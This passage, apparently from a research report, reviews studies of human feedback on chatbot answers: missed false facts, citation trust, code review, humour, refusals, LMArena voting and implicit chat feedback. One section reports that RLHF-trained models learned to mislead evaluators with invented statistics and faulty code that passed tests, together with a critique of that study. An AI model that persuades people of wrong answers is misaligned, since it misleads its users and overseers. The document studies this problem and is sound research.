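The researchers gave four language models three kinds of task: summarising a news article, describing a product and answering a how-to question. With human-written texts added for comparison, they had 900 answers. They then hired crowdworkers, people who do small online jobs for pay. One group scored each answer from 1 to 5 according to how happy they would be to receive it. A separate group marked whether it contained any of ten errors:

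- harmful or offensive content
- bad grammar or spelling
- exceeding a chatbot's scope, such as offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring the requested format or length
- irrelevant material
- false facts
- misrepresenting information in the request
- self-contradiction

Hosking and colleagues used Lasso regression to estimate how many points each error takes off the overall score. Let e1 be 1 if an answer contains the first error and 0 if it doesn't, and so on up to e10. The predicted score is

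score = b − w1 × e1 − w2 × e2 − … − w10 × e10

Here b is the score of an answer without errors, and each weight w is the cost of one error in points. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that bring the predictions closest to the real scores. Lasso adds a penalty for large weights, and in its usual form it minimises

½ × (average squared prediction error) + α × (|w1| + |w2| + … + |w10|)

The penalty shrinks every weight and sets a weight to zero if the corresponding error explains too little of the variation in scores. The researchers set α at 0.01.

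Refusals had the largest weight. False facts and misrepresentations of the request also lowered scores, but by much less. Four of the ten error types, including harmful content and bad grammar, had no weight.

People may still mind harmful or ungrammatical answers despite those zeros, because these errors were among the rarest, and Lasso shrinks the weights of rare errors most. If an error occurs in a share p of answers, independently of the other errors, the penalty reduces its weight by α / (p × (1 − p)) points. Crowdworkers marked two or three of the 900 answers as harmful, or about 0.3%. At that rate, harmful content would have to lower a rating by more than three points on a five-point scale to get any weight.

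The same calculation strengthens the result for refusals, which kept a much larger weight than false facts even though the penalty reduced it more. Crowdworkers marked refusals in about 2% of answers and false facts in about 6%, so the penalty took roughly half a point off the weight of refusals and 0.2 points off that of false facts.

### Confident answers and missed errors

The crowdworkers who marked errors agreed with one another much better about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about false facts (0.64). Hosking and colleagues suspected that a confident tone made false facts harder to spot. For a second experiment they produced 1,500 new answers, some with a hidden instruction to sound authoritative and persuasive, and others with an instruction to sound cautious and uncertain. They also checked 300 answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two sets of judges found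 false facts at these rates:

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

In answers that sounded confident, crowdworkers marked false facts less than a tenth as often as the researchers did, compared with more than half as often in answers that sounded cautious. The pattern was similar for misrepresentations of the request, which crowdworkers found in 2.6% of confident answers and the researchers in 19.3%.

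The researchers' percentages come from small samples. They divided their 300 answers among five instructions (the other two asked for simple or complex language), about 60 for each. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is about two answers and could easily be chance. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers is far too large to be chance, except perhaps in the cautious answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased.

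A third group of crowdworkers rated how assertive each answer was. These ratings correlated with the quality scores at 0.68, but that doesn't settle whether an assertive tone raises a score. People may reward the tone, or an answer may seem assertive because it is good. A model's knowledge of a subject could also make its answers both more assertive and more useful.

The hidden instructions give some evidence about cause, because the researchers controlled them. Answers written under the cautious instruction got the lowest scores, but that instruction changed more than the tone. It raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and one cautious model, asked how to make sloe gin, explained how to make ordinary gin instead, an answer people would have had good reason to mark down.

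Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. They take this as evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness faster than quality, but call it preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

### Missed or forgiven

A false fact may lower a rating only slightly because raters don't notice it, or because they notice it and don't mind, as with a charming error. The data mostly support the first reason. Hosking and colleagues told the error-marking group to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. In answers written without a special instruction, that group still marked false facts only about a fifth as often as the researchers did. The people who gave the overall scores weren't told to check anything, so they probably noticed even fewer false facts, whereas a refusal is obvious to any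 reader.

The group that marked errors also gave overall scores, and for almost every error type, their scores were more closely related to the errors than the other group's. People who look for errors apparently mark answers down for them. However, asking about false facts also suggests that they should matter, so the checklist may have changed which errors people minded, as well as which they noticed. Nobody asked the other group which errors they had noticed, so some of them may have seen false facts without lowering their scores. The experiment varied only confidence and complexity, so it can't show whether jokes or informality have a similar effect.

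### Citations that support nothing

Many chatbots now search the web and cite pages, which should make false claims easier to catch. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from members of the public who asked their own questions and compared answers from two such chatbots. In about 800 conversations, they used a language model to check whether each cited page supported its claim.

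The researchers added the number of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations to the Bradley-Terry formula given earlier. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. An answer that is one unit ahead on the researchers' scale in either kind, and otherwise equal, has about a 57% chance of winning. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

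These are correlations, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested for causation with a randomised experiment in which 4,927 American adults read answers from Google's AI search. References made people trust the answers more and feel more willing to share them, whether the links were valid, broken or invented.

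*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that trust rose even when the citations were random. Trust was lower among people who checked the citations, though people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check. Both experiments measured trust rather than votes, but they help explain the Search Arena result, because a citation can reassure people who don't open it, and they then vote for an answer containing an error they haven't noticed.

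### Researchers as raters

Experts are more discriminating about citations. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, set up a similar site for questions about scientific literature. In its first phase, 102 researchers voted, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. The site's coefficients differ sharply from those for the general public:

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena (public) | SciArena (researchers) |
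|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| More supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
| Greater length | 0.33 | 0.141 |

Researchers penalised bad citations about as much as they rewarded good ones. Expertise probably explains part of the difference, since a researcher may recognise a cited paper and know it is about something else. But SciArena also removed eye-catching formatting and gave both models the same papers to draw on, so voters had fewer superficial differences to judge by.

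Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes and separated the number of citations from the variety of sources. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one with more varied sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, judges with PhD-level expertise also penalised answers whose citations didn't match their own reference lists, a mistake readers can see without opening any of the sources.

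Votes on scientific answers can still favour quantity. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes a literature review in which the number of citations had an almost decisive effect on the vote. Answers that cited fewer but more representative works often lost to answers with more citations, even when they interpreted those works well.

Experts' advantage extends beyond facts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares how experts and crowdworkers rated supportive conversations. In some of its examples, crowdworkers disagreed about whether a reply dismissed or validated someone's feelings, but no two experts ever did.

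### False claims in long answers

Annotators also miss errors when a text has no citations to reassure them. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) took pairs of similar long answers and planted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates in one answer of each pair. When the three annotators expressed a preference, they chose the more accurate answer 76.83% of the time, about as often as someone who spotted the errors in 54% of the pairs and guessed in the rest. The 76.83% excludes ties, so the annotators may have spotted errors in a smaller share of all the pairs.

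People who are looking for false claims miss them too. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a second check of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled as consistent with their source texts. The researchers judged each possible error suggested by a language model and found factual inconsistencies in 128 of the summaries, about a quarter. Indifference can't explain this, because the earlier annotators' job was to check the summaries' accuracy.

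### Code that looks right

Many people accept AI-written code after a glance, even though code seems easier to judge because they can run it. In a survey of 116 people for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25.0% said they read every line of AI-written code before running it. Almost all (99.1%) had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who accepted code because it "looks right" reported such bugs more often (a correlation of 0.66). These answers are self-reports, and careless readers may report more bugs because they use AI for more code.

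Lack of expertise makes this worse. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), business users checked data analyses written by AI. They didn't find any flaw consistently, and all of them missed some of the safety-critical ones. They were better at spotting faulty logic than at noticing what an analysis had left out. Most didn't notice that an analysis of peak sales ignored the seasons, although they worked with sales figures and didn't need to know programming to see the problem.

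Developers may also knowingly accept imperfect code. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared developers' choices with those of 13 language models acting as judges. Developers choosing between two ways of completing their own code gave less weight than the models did to whether the code worked, and more to whether it was clear. A developer might prefer clear code with a small fault because it is easy to repair. But the researchers didn't ask whether developers had noticed the faults, and developers could have known things about their projects that the models couldn't see.

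Correctness still affects which responses people prefer. *SWE-IF* (2025) reports that, across 31 models, a combined measure of working code and following instructions predicted people's preferences much better than either did alone.

Letting voters run the code may help them judge it. On *BigCodeArena* (2025), where users run the code before voting, two programmers with more than five years' experience re-judged 470 conversations. They agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time, so the voters agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. In Search Arena, experts agreed with users on 68% of votes, excluding ties. The tasks are too different to attribute the whole gap to running the code. Voters and experts can also agree and both be wrong, because they can miss the same bug if they try the same simple inputs.

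### Answers trained to persuade

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training teaches a model to make wrong answers look right, using questions about long stories and programming problems. They recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer with the story in front of them, and 10 students who knew Python, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The share of wrong answers that they accepted as correct rose after training:

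| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward based on people's judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward based on public votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly improved. The trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics that evaluators found convincing, and wrote faulty programs that passed every test the students thought of. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't being less careful.

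In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in how Wen and colleagues trained the models. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or pieces of words, but the training program cut them off after fewer than 500, so the model couldn't have worked out the correct answer to about 87% of the questions. The reward model never received the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding plausible.

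When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They retested only the version that used public votes and didn't repeat the experiment with human evaluators.

Their criticism undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF readily produces misleading answers. It matters less for the experiment's findings about evaluators, who had the full text of each story and a financial reason to be right. Even before the disputed training, they accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers about stories. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish paid annotators from ordinary users. They have no doubt that training on users' feedback can make a model misleading, because they say this has already happened in commercial products.

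## Whether humour wins votes: Reddit, LMArena and other preference data

Paid annotators and ordinary users also differ over jokes. On Reddit, where readers vote on each other's comments, a witty one-liner does slightly better than a serious reply of the same length. People recruited to compare chatbots' answers have tended to vote against jokes or informal language. These results measure how people rated replies, not whether anyone noticed or reported an error.

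### Voting on LMArena

The largest public source of such votes is LMArena, a website first called Chatbot Arena and later renamed Arena. A visitor types any request, two anonymous chatbots answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the chatbots' names. It turns the votes into a leaderboard that AI companies cite in their announcements.

The leaderboard uses the Bradley-Terry formula given earlier, on the scale that chess players know as Elo:

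P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's score − B's score) / 400))

A model that leads by 50 points should win about 57% of votes, and one that leads by 112 should win about 66%.

Voters don't have to explain their choices, so Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, had GPT-4o infer the reasons behind 18,319 votes and sorted most of them into 21 kinds. Clarity appeared in 48% of votes, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29%, and humour in about 5% at most. Humour stood out in arts and humanities and was almost absent from computer science. The count covers only what people liked about winning answers, so it can't show how often humorous answers lost.

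### How to estimate what a joke is worth

To find out whether humour wins votes, researchers have to compare the responses people preferred with the ones they rejected. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this for seven preference datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, without deciding in advance which qualities to look for.

The researchers first identified how paired answers differ. They used a program to convert each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, of which about four were active in a typical pair.

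At that stage a feature is a number with no description. The researchers showed GPT-5 five pairs in which the number was especially large and asked what distinguished the two answers. A smaller model then read 300 other pairs and judged which answer fitted GPT-5's description better. If its judgments didn't track the feature, the researchers dropped the feature. On average, they kept about 20 of the 32.

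Finally, they estimated how each feature was related to people's choices:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + β × z + γ × L)))

Here z is the amount of the feature in A minus the amount in B, and L is A's word count minus B's. The constants a, β and γ are the values that best fit the recorded choices. Including L prevents a feature from looking popular just because it makes answers longer.

The researchers report each effect as A's win rate when A has more of the feature minus A's win rate when B has more. An effect of 3 percentage points therefore means that, other things being equal, the answer with more of the feature wins about 51.5% of the time.

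### What jokes gain and refusals cost

The datasets come from very different people. The Reddit data consists of pairs of comments by human users, in which the winning comment has at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser. HH-RLHF contains comparisons that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. PRISM's annotators talked to 21 models, often about contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety.

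| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Joke or one-liner instead of detailed guidance | +3 |
| Reddit | Curt, dismissive quip with no practical advice | −3 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity | +14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone that avoids inflammatory language | +9 |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
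| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| LMArena | Refusal of the request | −31 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfilling a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 |

The 3-point effect of a joke could easily be due to chance. Fifteen of the 25 Reddit features had larger effects than joking did, but only 12 were statistically significant. The figure also compares a joke with a serious comment of equal length, and readers seldom face that choice because useful advice usually takes more than one line.

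Movva and colleagues provide better evidence of whether humour wins or loses votes. They had a language model look for the same 12 features in 10,000 pairs of answers from each of five datasets. Giving a flippant joke instead of advice made an answer more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena, but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters strongly preferred an informal tone with jokes, exclamations and emojis. PRISM's raters disliked that tone, and this was the largest effect of all.

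The difference could come from the subjects as much as from the paid annotators' sense of humour, since anyone who asks about abortion may not want a joke. The preference for humour can also be larger than on Reddit. In the Tulu 3 mixture, a collection for training open models, an answer lost 12 points for having a serious tone without playful elements, though a language model rather than people chose most of the preferred answers there.

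Refusals had a much larger effect on LMArena than jokes did on Reddit. On the scale that reward models use, LMArena's drop of 31 percentage points puts the refusing answer about 0.64 behind, while Reddit's 3 points put the joke about 0.06 ahead. The funny wrong answer in the earlier invented example led by 0.41, and the Reddit figures provide no evidence that a joke alone produces a lead that large.

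Dislike of refusals depends on the audience too. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked down refusals more than any other error, but in PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, answers that complied with harmful requests tended to lose. On LMArena, the strongest examples of the refusal feature were refusals that Movva and colleagues considered correct, yet voters overwhelmingly chose the other answer.

All of these effects are correlations. Answers with jokes may be better or worse in other ways, and the features don't capture everything that voters respond to. The features accounted for 93% of a specially trained reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. A reward model can still learn to favour jokes from a correlation alone.

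### Common traits and rare ones

A trait that strongly affects a few votes may matter less overall than one that slightly affects many. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, combine both considerations in a single measure. They had a language model compare pairs of answers on 40 traits, including humour, and calculated

strength = relevance × (2p − 1)

where relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer shows more of the trait, and p is the share of those pairs in which that answer won. Strength runs from −1 to 1.

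In 10,000 LMArena comparisons from the summer of 2024, structured formatting had a strength of 0.17, verbosity 0.16, confident statements 0.10 and refusal −0.05. The refusal figure is compatible with a loss of 31 points, because Movva and colleagues found a difference in refusal in just 16% of LMArena pairs. A 31-point loss in those pairs would give a strength of 0.16 × −0.31, or −0.05. The samples differ, so the exact match is partly luck.

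Humour wasn't among the five most encouraged or five most discouraged traits, so its strength, if significant, was between −0.03 and 0.10. That could mean voters didn't care about jokes or that few answers contained any.

Findeis and colleagues confirm that PRISM's annotators preferred polite and less casual language. In MultiPref, a dataset in which several annotators judged each pair of responses, both experts and non-experts favoured formal language (0.10 to 0.13). GPT-4 Turbo favoured it more strongly on the same pairs (0.17), so replacing human raters with an AI judge might further reduce the reward for informality.

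### Jokes and wrong answers

None of this shows whether people forgive a false statement because it is funny. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness might dominate those votes and the features they used probably couldn't detect it. The study would therefore have excluded a chatbot's miscount of the letters in "blueberry", even if it came with a good joke.

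One kind of false statement apparently remained. In some LMArena comparisons, one chatbot claimed that it could provide images while its rival admitted that it couldn't. Answers with this claim lost 3 points, about a tenth of what refusals lost and probably too few to be statistically significant. Voters may have missed the falsehood, forgiven it or liked something else in the answer.

An older study, *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), kept the technical questions. It investigated why the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, did about as well on LMArena as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, even though both beat it on standard tests of knowledge. GPT-4o read batches of paired answers and suggested how the models differed, then two other models scored each pair on those differences.

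Llama 3 was funnier and friendlier than its rivals, used more formatting and commented less on ethics. Each trait was associated with winning votes. Together, they predicted the winner 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so they explain part of Llama's popularity but not most individual votes.

Funnier answers tended to win on writing, the humanities and general chat, but they tended to lose on science, mathematics and coding, where rigorous reasoning mattered most. This suggests that voters don't generally let a joke make up for a poor technical answer. But Llama was the funnier model and also scored lower on standard tests, so its funnier answers may have lost because they contained more mistakes. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a trait's influence from that of accuracy.

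### The Llama 4 that Meta sent to the arena

A year later, Meta submitted a chattier model to LMArena than the one it released. On 5 April 2025 it published Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download, and its announcement gave an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison quoted the announcement and reported that Maverick was in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then added a correction saying that the model on the leaderboard wasn't the one Meta had released.

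LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. It said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and it changed its rules. The old rules had not specifically forbidden customised versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, and Meta had labelled the model experimental. The public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when LMArena tested it.

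The published answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes. Findeis and colleagues gave the public version the same prompts and compared the two. This time, strength measures how consistently a trait distinguished the experimental version from the public one:

| Trait | Strength in the experimental version |
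|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
| Engages more with the user | 0.95 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |
| More formal language | −0.37 |

A strength of 0.97 means that the experimental version was wordier in about 98% of pairs. It also followed formatting instructions somewhat less strictly, but anyone who looked only at the ranking would have missed this fault because the version was popular with voters.

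Meta changed so many traits at once that the case can't isolate the effect of friendliness, and humour wasn't among the five traits that increased most. It does show that a company could tune a chatbot's manner to appeal to voters and get a much higher rank than its released model received.

### Correcting the ranking or correcting the votes

LMArena had already begun to adjust its scores for style. It introduced a control for formatting in August 2024 and one for sentiment in April 2025. Such a control adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

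P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) + c × s)))

Here s is the difference in style between the answers, such as how many more headings A has, and c is how much that style helps any model win. If a chatbot wins mainly because of its headings, the formula attributes the wins to the headings and lowers the chatbot's own score, r.

This corrects the leaderboard but not the votes, so a developer that trains on the raw votes still rewards headings. Humour is also harder to control for because it is harder to measure. A program can count headings and emojis more easily than it can recognise a joke, and a cheerful tone isn't necessarily funny.

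Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on LMArena's data and tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test on which guessing would score 25%. The model scored 8.9%, which means it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. The researchers then took the pairs in which one answer most clearly refused and the other complied, and swapped the labels to make the refusal the winner. After 1,000 swaps, a newly trained model scored 46.2%. Its results on other skills, including mathematics and following instructions, didn't change significantly.

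The repair was small relative to the data, since the two LMArena releases the researchers used had about 240,000 comparisons before filtering. But the improved model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and they tested only a reward model, not a chatbot trained with it. Some of the swaps are also debatable. In one example, a user asked for a written interview with a plane-crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers. One chatbot wrote it and the other declined. A reader might consider the interview black comedy, in which case swapping the labels would teach the reward model to favour a needless refusal.

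When the researchers recalculated the leaderboard after the swaps, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Maverick's high rank apparently came partly from how seldom it refused, as well as from its manner.

For matters of taste, developers can learn each person's preferences instead of overruling them. Movva and colleagues tried this with paragraphs versus lists, the feature on which annotators in one dataset differed most. An estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning each frequent annotator's taste from up to 16 of their conversations slightly improved predictions of their other choices. The researchers didn't test humour, but a similar approach could give jokes to people who like them without making the chatbot flippant with everyone else.

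Relabelling charming errors would be harder than relabelling refusals. A developer could search for jokes that replace an answer and count them as losses, but some users want the joke. If the joke accompanies a false fact, a feature that detects humour won't reveal the error.

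## Chat logs and click rates: who gives feedback and whether the bias can be corrected

People visit LMArena to vote, but most people who use a chatbot for work never rate its answers. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) measured how often programmers at Google rate Cider Chat, an assistant they can consult while writing code. Over nine weeks in spring 2025, 372 randomly chosen users, all fairly active, sent it about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down about 200 times, covering 0.6% of the messages and 2% of the conversations.

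People choose when to click, so the other 98% of conversations may have gone better or worse than the rated ones. This problem is called selection bias. Developers can try to correct for it by looking for opinions in what users type or by adjusting the click data statistically. Both methods recover some information about people who don't click, but neither works well for people who are amused.

### What users type instead of clicking

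Nam and colleagues had a language model rate the feeling in each message on a five-point scale, from extremely negative to extremely positive. They left out the first message of each conversation, since it can't be a reaction to anything. Programmers paste in error messages, which the model tended to misclassify as complaints, so in a second step they removed the pasted text and rated only what the person had written.

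The model detected negative feelings in about 7% of messages and positive feelings in about 1%, which is 13 times as many reactions as the thumbs ratings recorded. Only about 0.2% of messages were extremely negative, such as "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!", and 0.03% were extremely positive.

Two of the researchers then read a sample of messages in context. They agreed with the model's label on 85% of the negative messages, 69% of the positive ones and 75% of the neutral ones. The errors on neutral messages matter most because the model had labeled about 27,000 messages neutral. If the sample was typical, nearly 7,000 of those showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction that the model missed, more than twice as many as it found.

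Complaints probably outnumbered praise because a programmer who needs working code has to say what is wrong, while one who already has it can move on. Users who don't need the answer have less reason to complain. Someone who asks how many b's are in "blueberry" just to see what happens can enjoy the wrong number and leave.

The typed messages measure how people felt about an answer, and Nam and colleagues warn that a user may be satisfied with one that is subtly wrong. Still, users whose messages were more negative in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four (a correlation of 0.15).

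### Implicit feedback as a training signal

Developers can also sort messages by what the user is doing. Liu and colleagues labelled conversations from two public collections using five kinds of feedback, ranging from praise to correcting an error. The LMSYS conversations come from the site that became LMArena, where people were mostly testing chatbots. WildChat users got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their logs.

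Feedback was more common later in a conversation. In the WildChat sample, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS, the figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25. These figures are high partly because the categories are broad enough to count even a request for more detail as negative feedback. The LMSYS conversations were also ones in which earlier researchers had found feedback.

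Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, searched all 148,715 WildChat conversations that went beyond a single exchange. They gave GPT-4 a list of nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction, and it found at least one sign in about 12.8% of the conversations. Human annotators applied the same lists to a sample of 50 conversations. Their most common labels, along with joking, were as follows:

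| Sign of satisfaction | Share of satisfaction labels | Sign of dissatisfaction | Share of dissatisfaction labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 30.4% | Asks for a revision or repeats the question | 50.4% |
| Thanks or compliments | 19.8% | Points out a factual error | 18.6% |
| Says the answer is getting better | 18.4% | Expresses annoyance or frustration | 9.6% |
| Agrees or says they understand | 15.5% | Wants a different style | 7.0% |
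| Jokes with the chatbot or challenges it in a friendly way | 3.5% | Wants more detail | 5.5% |

The figure for joking is very uncertain, since the percentages imply only ten such labels out of 283. GPT-4 missed about half of the messages in which the annotators saw dissatisfaction, so the true share of conversations with feedback is probably higher than 12.8%.

When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort messages into praise, complaints and neither, only 26% of the messages it labelled as praise were praise. Such errors are one reason implicit feedback is a noisy training signal.

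Genuine praise can also reward the wrong behaviour. Some users praised a chatbot for answering a request it should have refused, and some used praise to coax it into going further. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average and less well written. Refusals lose a chatbot many votes on LMArena, but they explained few of the typed complaints. Less than 3% of answers were refusals, whether users then praised the chatbot, complained or did neither.

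To test complaints as a training signal, Liu and colleagues took answers that had drawn complaints and had a stronger model write replacements, some from scratch and others with the complaint in view. They then trained two small models on each set of replacements, once with conversations from LMSYS and once with conversations from WildChat. On MT-Bench, which has short questions, models trained on the replacements written with the complaint in view did better in three of the four comparisons. For example, one model scored 6.86 rather than 6.38. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder, these replacements led to worse results in all four comparisons, and the same model scored 23.4 rather than 28.0.

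Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess what users leave unsaid may follow detailed instructions less closely. The experiment used models from 2023, and newer ones might make better use of complaints. But a complaint doesn't necessarily improve the next model, even if a program detects it correctly.

### How a program would classify "haha, no"

Suppose a user asks how many b's are in "blueberry", is told three, and types "haha, no". The message shows that the user noticed the error, enjoyed it and rejected the answer. A program that stores only approval or disapproval would lose either the enjoyment or the rejection.

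Researchers have used typed laughter as a reward to train chatbots before. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, put more than 40 small chatbots online with buttons for voting on their replies. They compared the votes with 30 signals that a program could compute from the conversation. User laughter was among the few that correlated with the votes, so they used it as a reward. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), which describes the same training method, measures laughter by counting every "ha" in the user's reply.

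Jaques and colleagues found that people rated a chatbot trained on laughter about as highly as one trained on votes, with both scoring 2.53 out of 7 for quality. They concluded that votes were too rare to train on and that signals such as laughter or sentiment were more plentiful. But they didn't separate laughter at jokes from laughter at mistakes. The chatbots were so clumsy that some of the laughter was probably at mistakes, which the training would also have rewarded.

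The four methods would probably treat "haha, no" differently:

| Method | What it records | Likely result for "haha, no" |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | One kind of feedback per message, or none | A complaint, with no record of the laughter |
| Shi and colleagues | Every sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction that applies | Both satisfied (joking) and dissatisfied (pointing out an error) |
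| Nam and colleagues | One overall feeling per message | Neutral or negative, but possibly "extremely positive" with a laughing emoji |
| *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* | The number of times "ha" appears | Positive, with a count of two |

These results follow from the methods' written rules, and nobody seems to have run the message through all four methods. The emoji matters because the instructions for Cider Chat's messages list "happy emojis" as a sign of extreme positivity and sarcasm as a possible sign of extreme negativity. The model that applied them received only the user's message, so it couldn't distinguish laughter at a joke from laughter at a miscount.

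Only the method of Shi and colleagues would keep both the laughter and the complaint. They then collected the answers that had caused dissatisfaction and used them in training as examples of what people don't want. The miscount would be among these examples if the user typed "haha, no", but "haha" alone would probably count as satisfaction, and the miscount would be left out.

A search found no studies that code users' laughter or amusement after a chatbot's mistake. The closest, *Why Do We Laugh?* (2025), uses a partly automated method to sort the reasons for laughter in spontaneous text conversations, but it isn't about AI errors. Researchers who filmed people laughing at a faulty robot at least knew which mistake had caused the laughter. Nobody appears to have measured how often chatbot users laugh at a mistake, or how often those who laugh also object.

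### Why people don't explain what went wrong

Chat logs can't show why someone gave no feedback. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people directly. Eleven were experienced users who relied on chatbots for demanding work such as coding and research, and the other five mainly used them for simpler tasks, such as general questions or clothing recommendations. They identified four barriers to useful feedback.

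The barrier of common ground arises when the chatbot loses track of the goal and the user gives up trying to restore it. Ten of the 16 participants described this drift, and some restarted the conversation or finished the job themselves. The barrier of verifiability is the effort of checking an answer. One participant looked only at the overall structure, calling this "more of a gut check".

The barrier of communication affects people who can tell that an answer is wrong but can't explain why. The barrier of informativeness arises when a user gives the chatbot too little to work with. "Most of the time, out of sheer laziness, I just reprompt it," one user said. The less experienced users often gave up on a failed conversation, and some hadn't known they could give feedback.

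These barriers affect some kinds of error more than others. The effort of checking mostly keeps people from reporting false facts, which they can't spot without looking them up, while the difficulty of explaining a fault mostly keeps them from reporting problems with tone and style. Neither barrier should stop someone from reporting a miscounted letter, since anyone can check the count in seconds and describe the error in a few words. If such errors go unreported, people probably don't mind them or don't think a report is worth the trouble.

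Amusement isn't one of the four barriers, but the interviews were unlikely to reveal it. The researchers asked people to recall unsatisfactory conversations, and someone who enjoyed a mistake might not think of that conversation. They also interviewed too few people to estimate how common each barrier is. The study is about why people give poor feedback to the chatbot, and the developer may never see that feedback.

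The researchers also built FeedbackGPT, a chat window designed to lower the barriers to giving feedback. Users can highlight a passage in green or red and comment on it, compare two answers side by side, or open a panel with clarifying questions from the model. Twenty people did one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ChatGPT, and gave better and more frequent feedback with FeedbackGPT.

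Highlighting could help with charming errors, because a user could mark a stray goblin in red without giving the whole answer a low rating. But a user who liked the goblin might mark it in green, and the developer would still get positive feedback on an error. *Feedback by Design* didn't test either possibility.

### Reweighting the clicks

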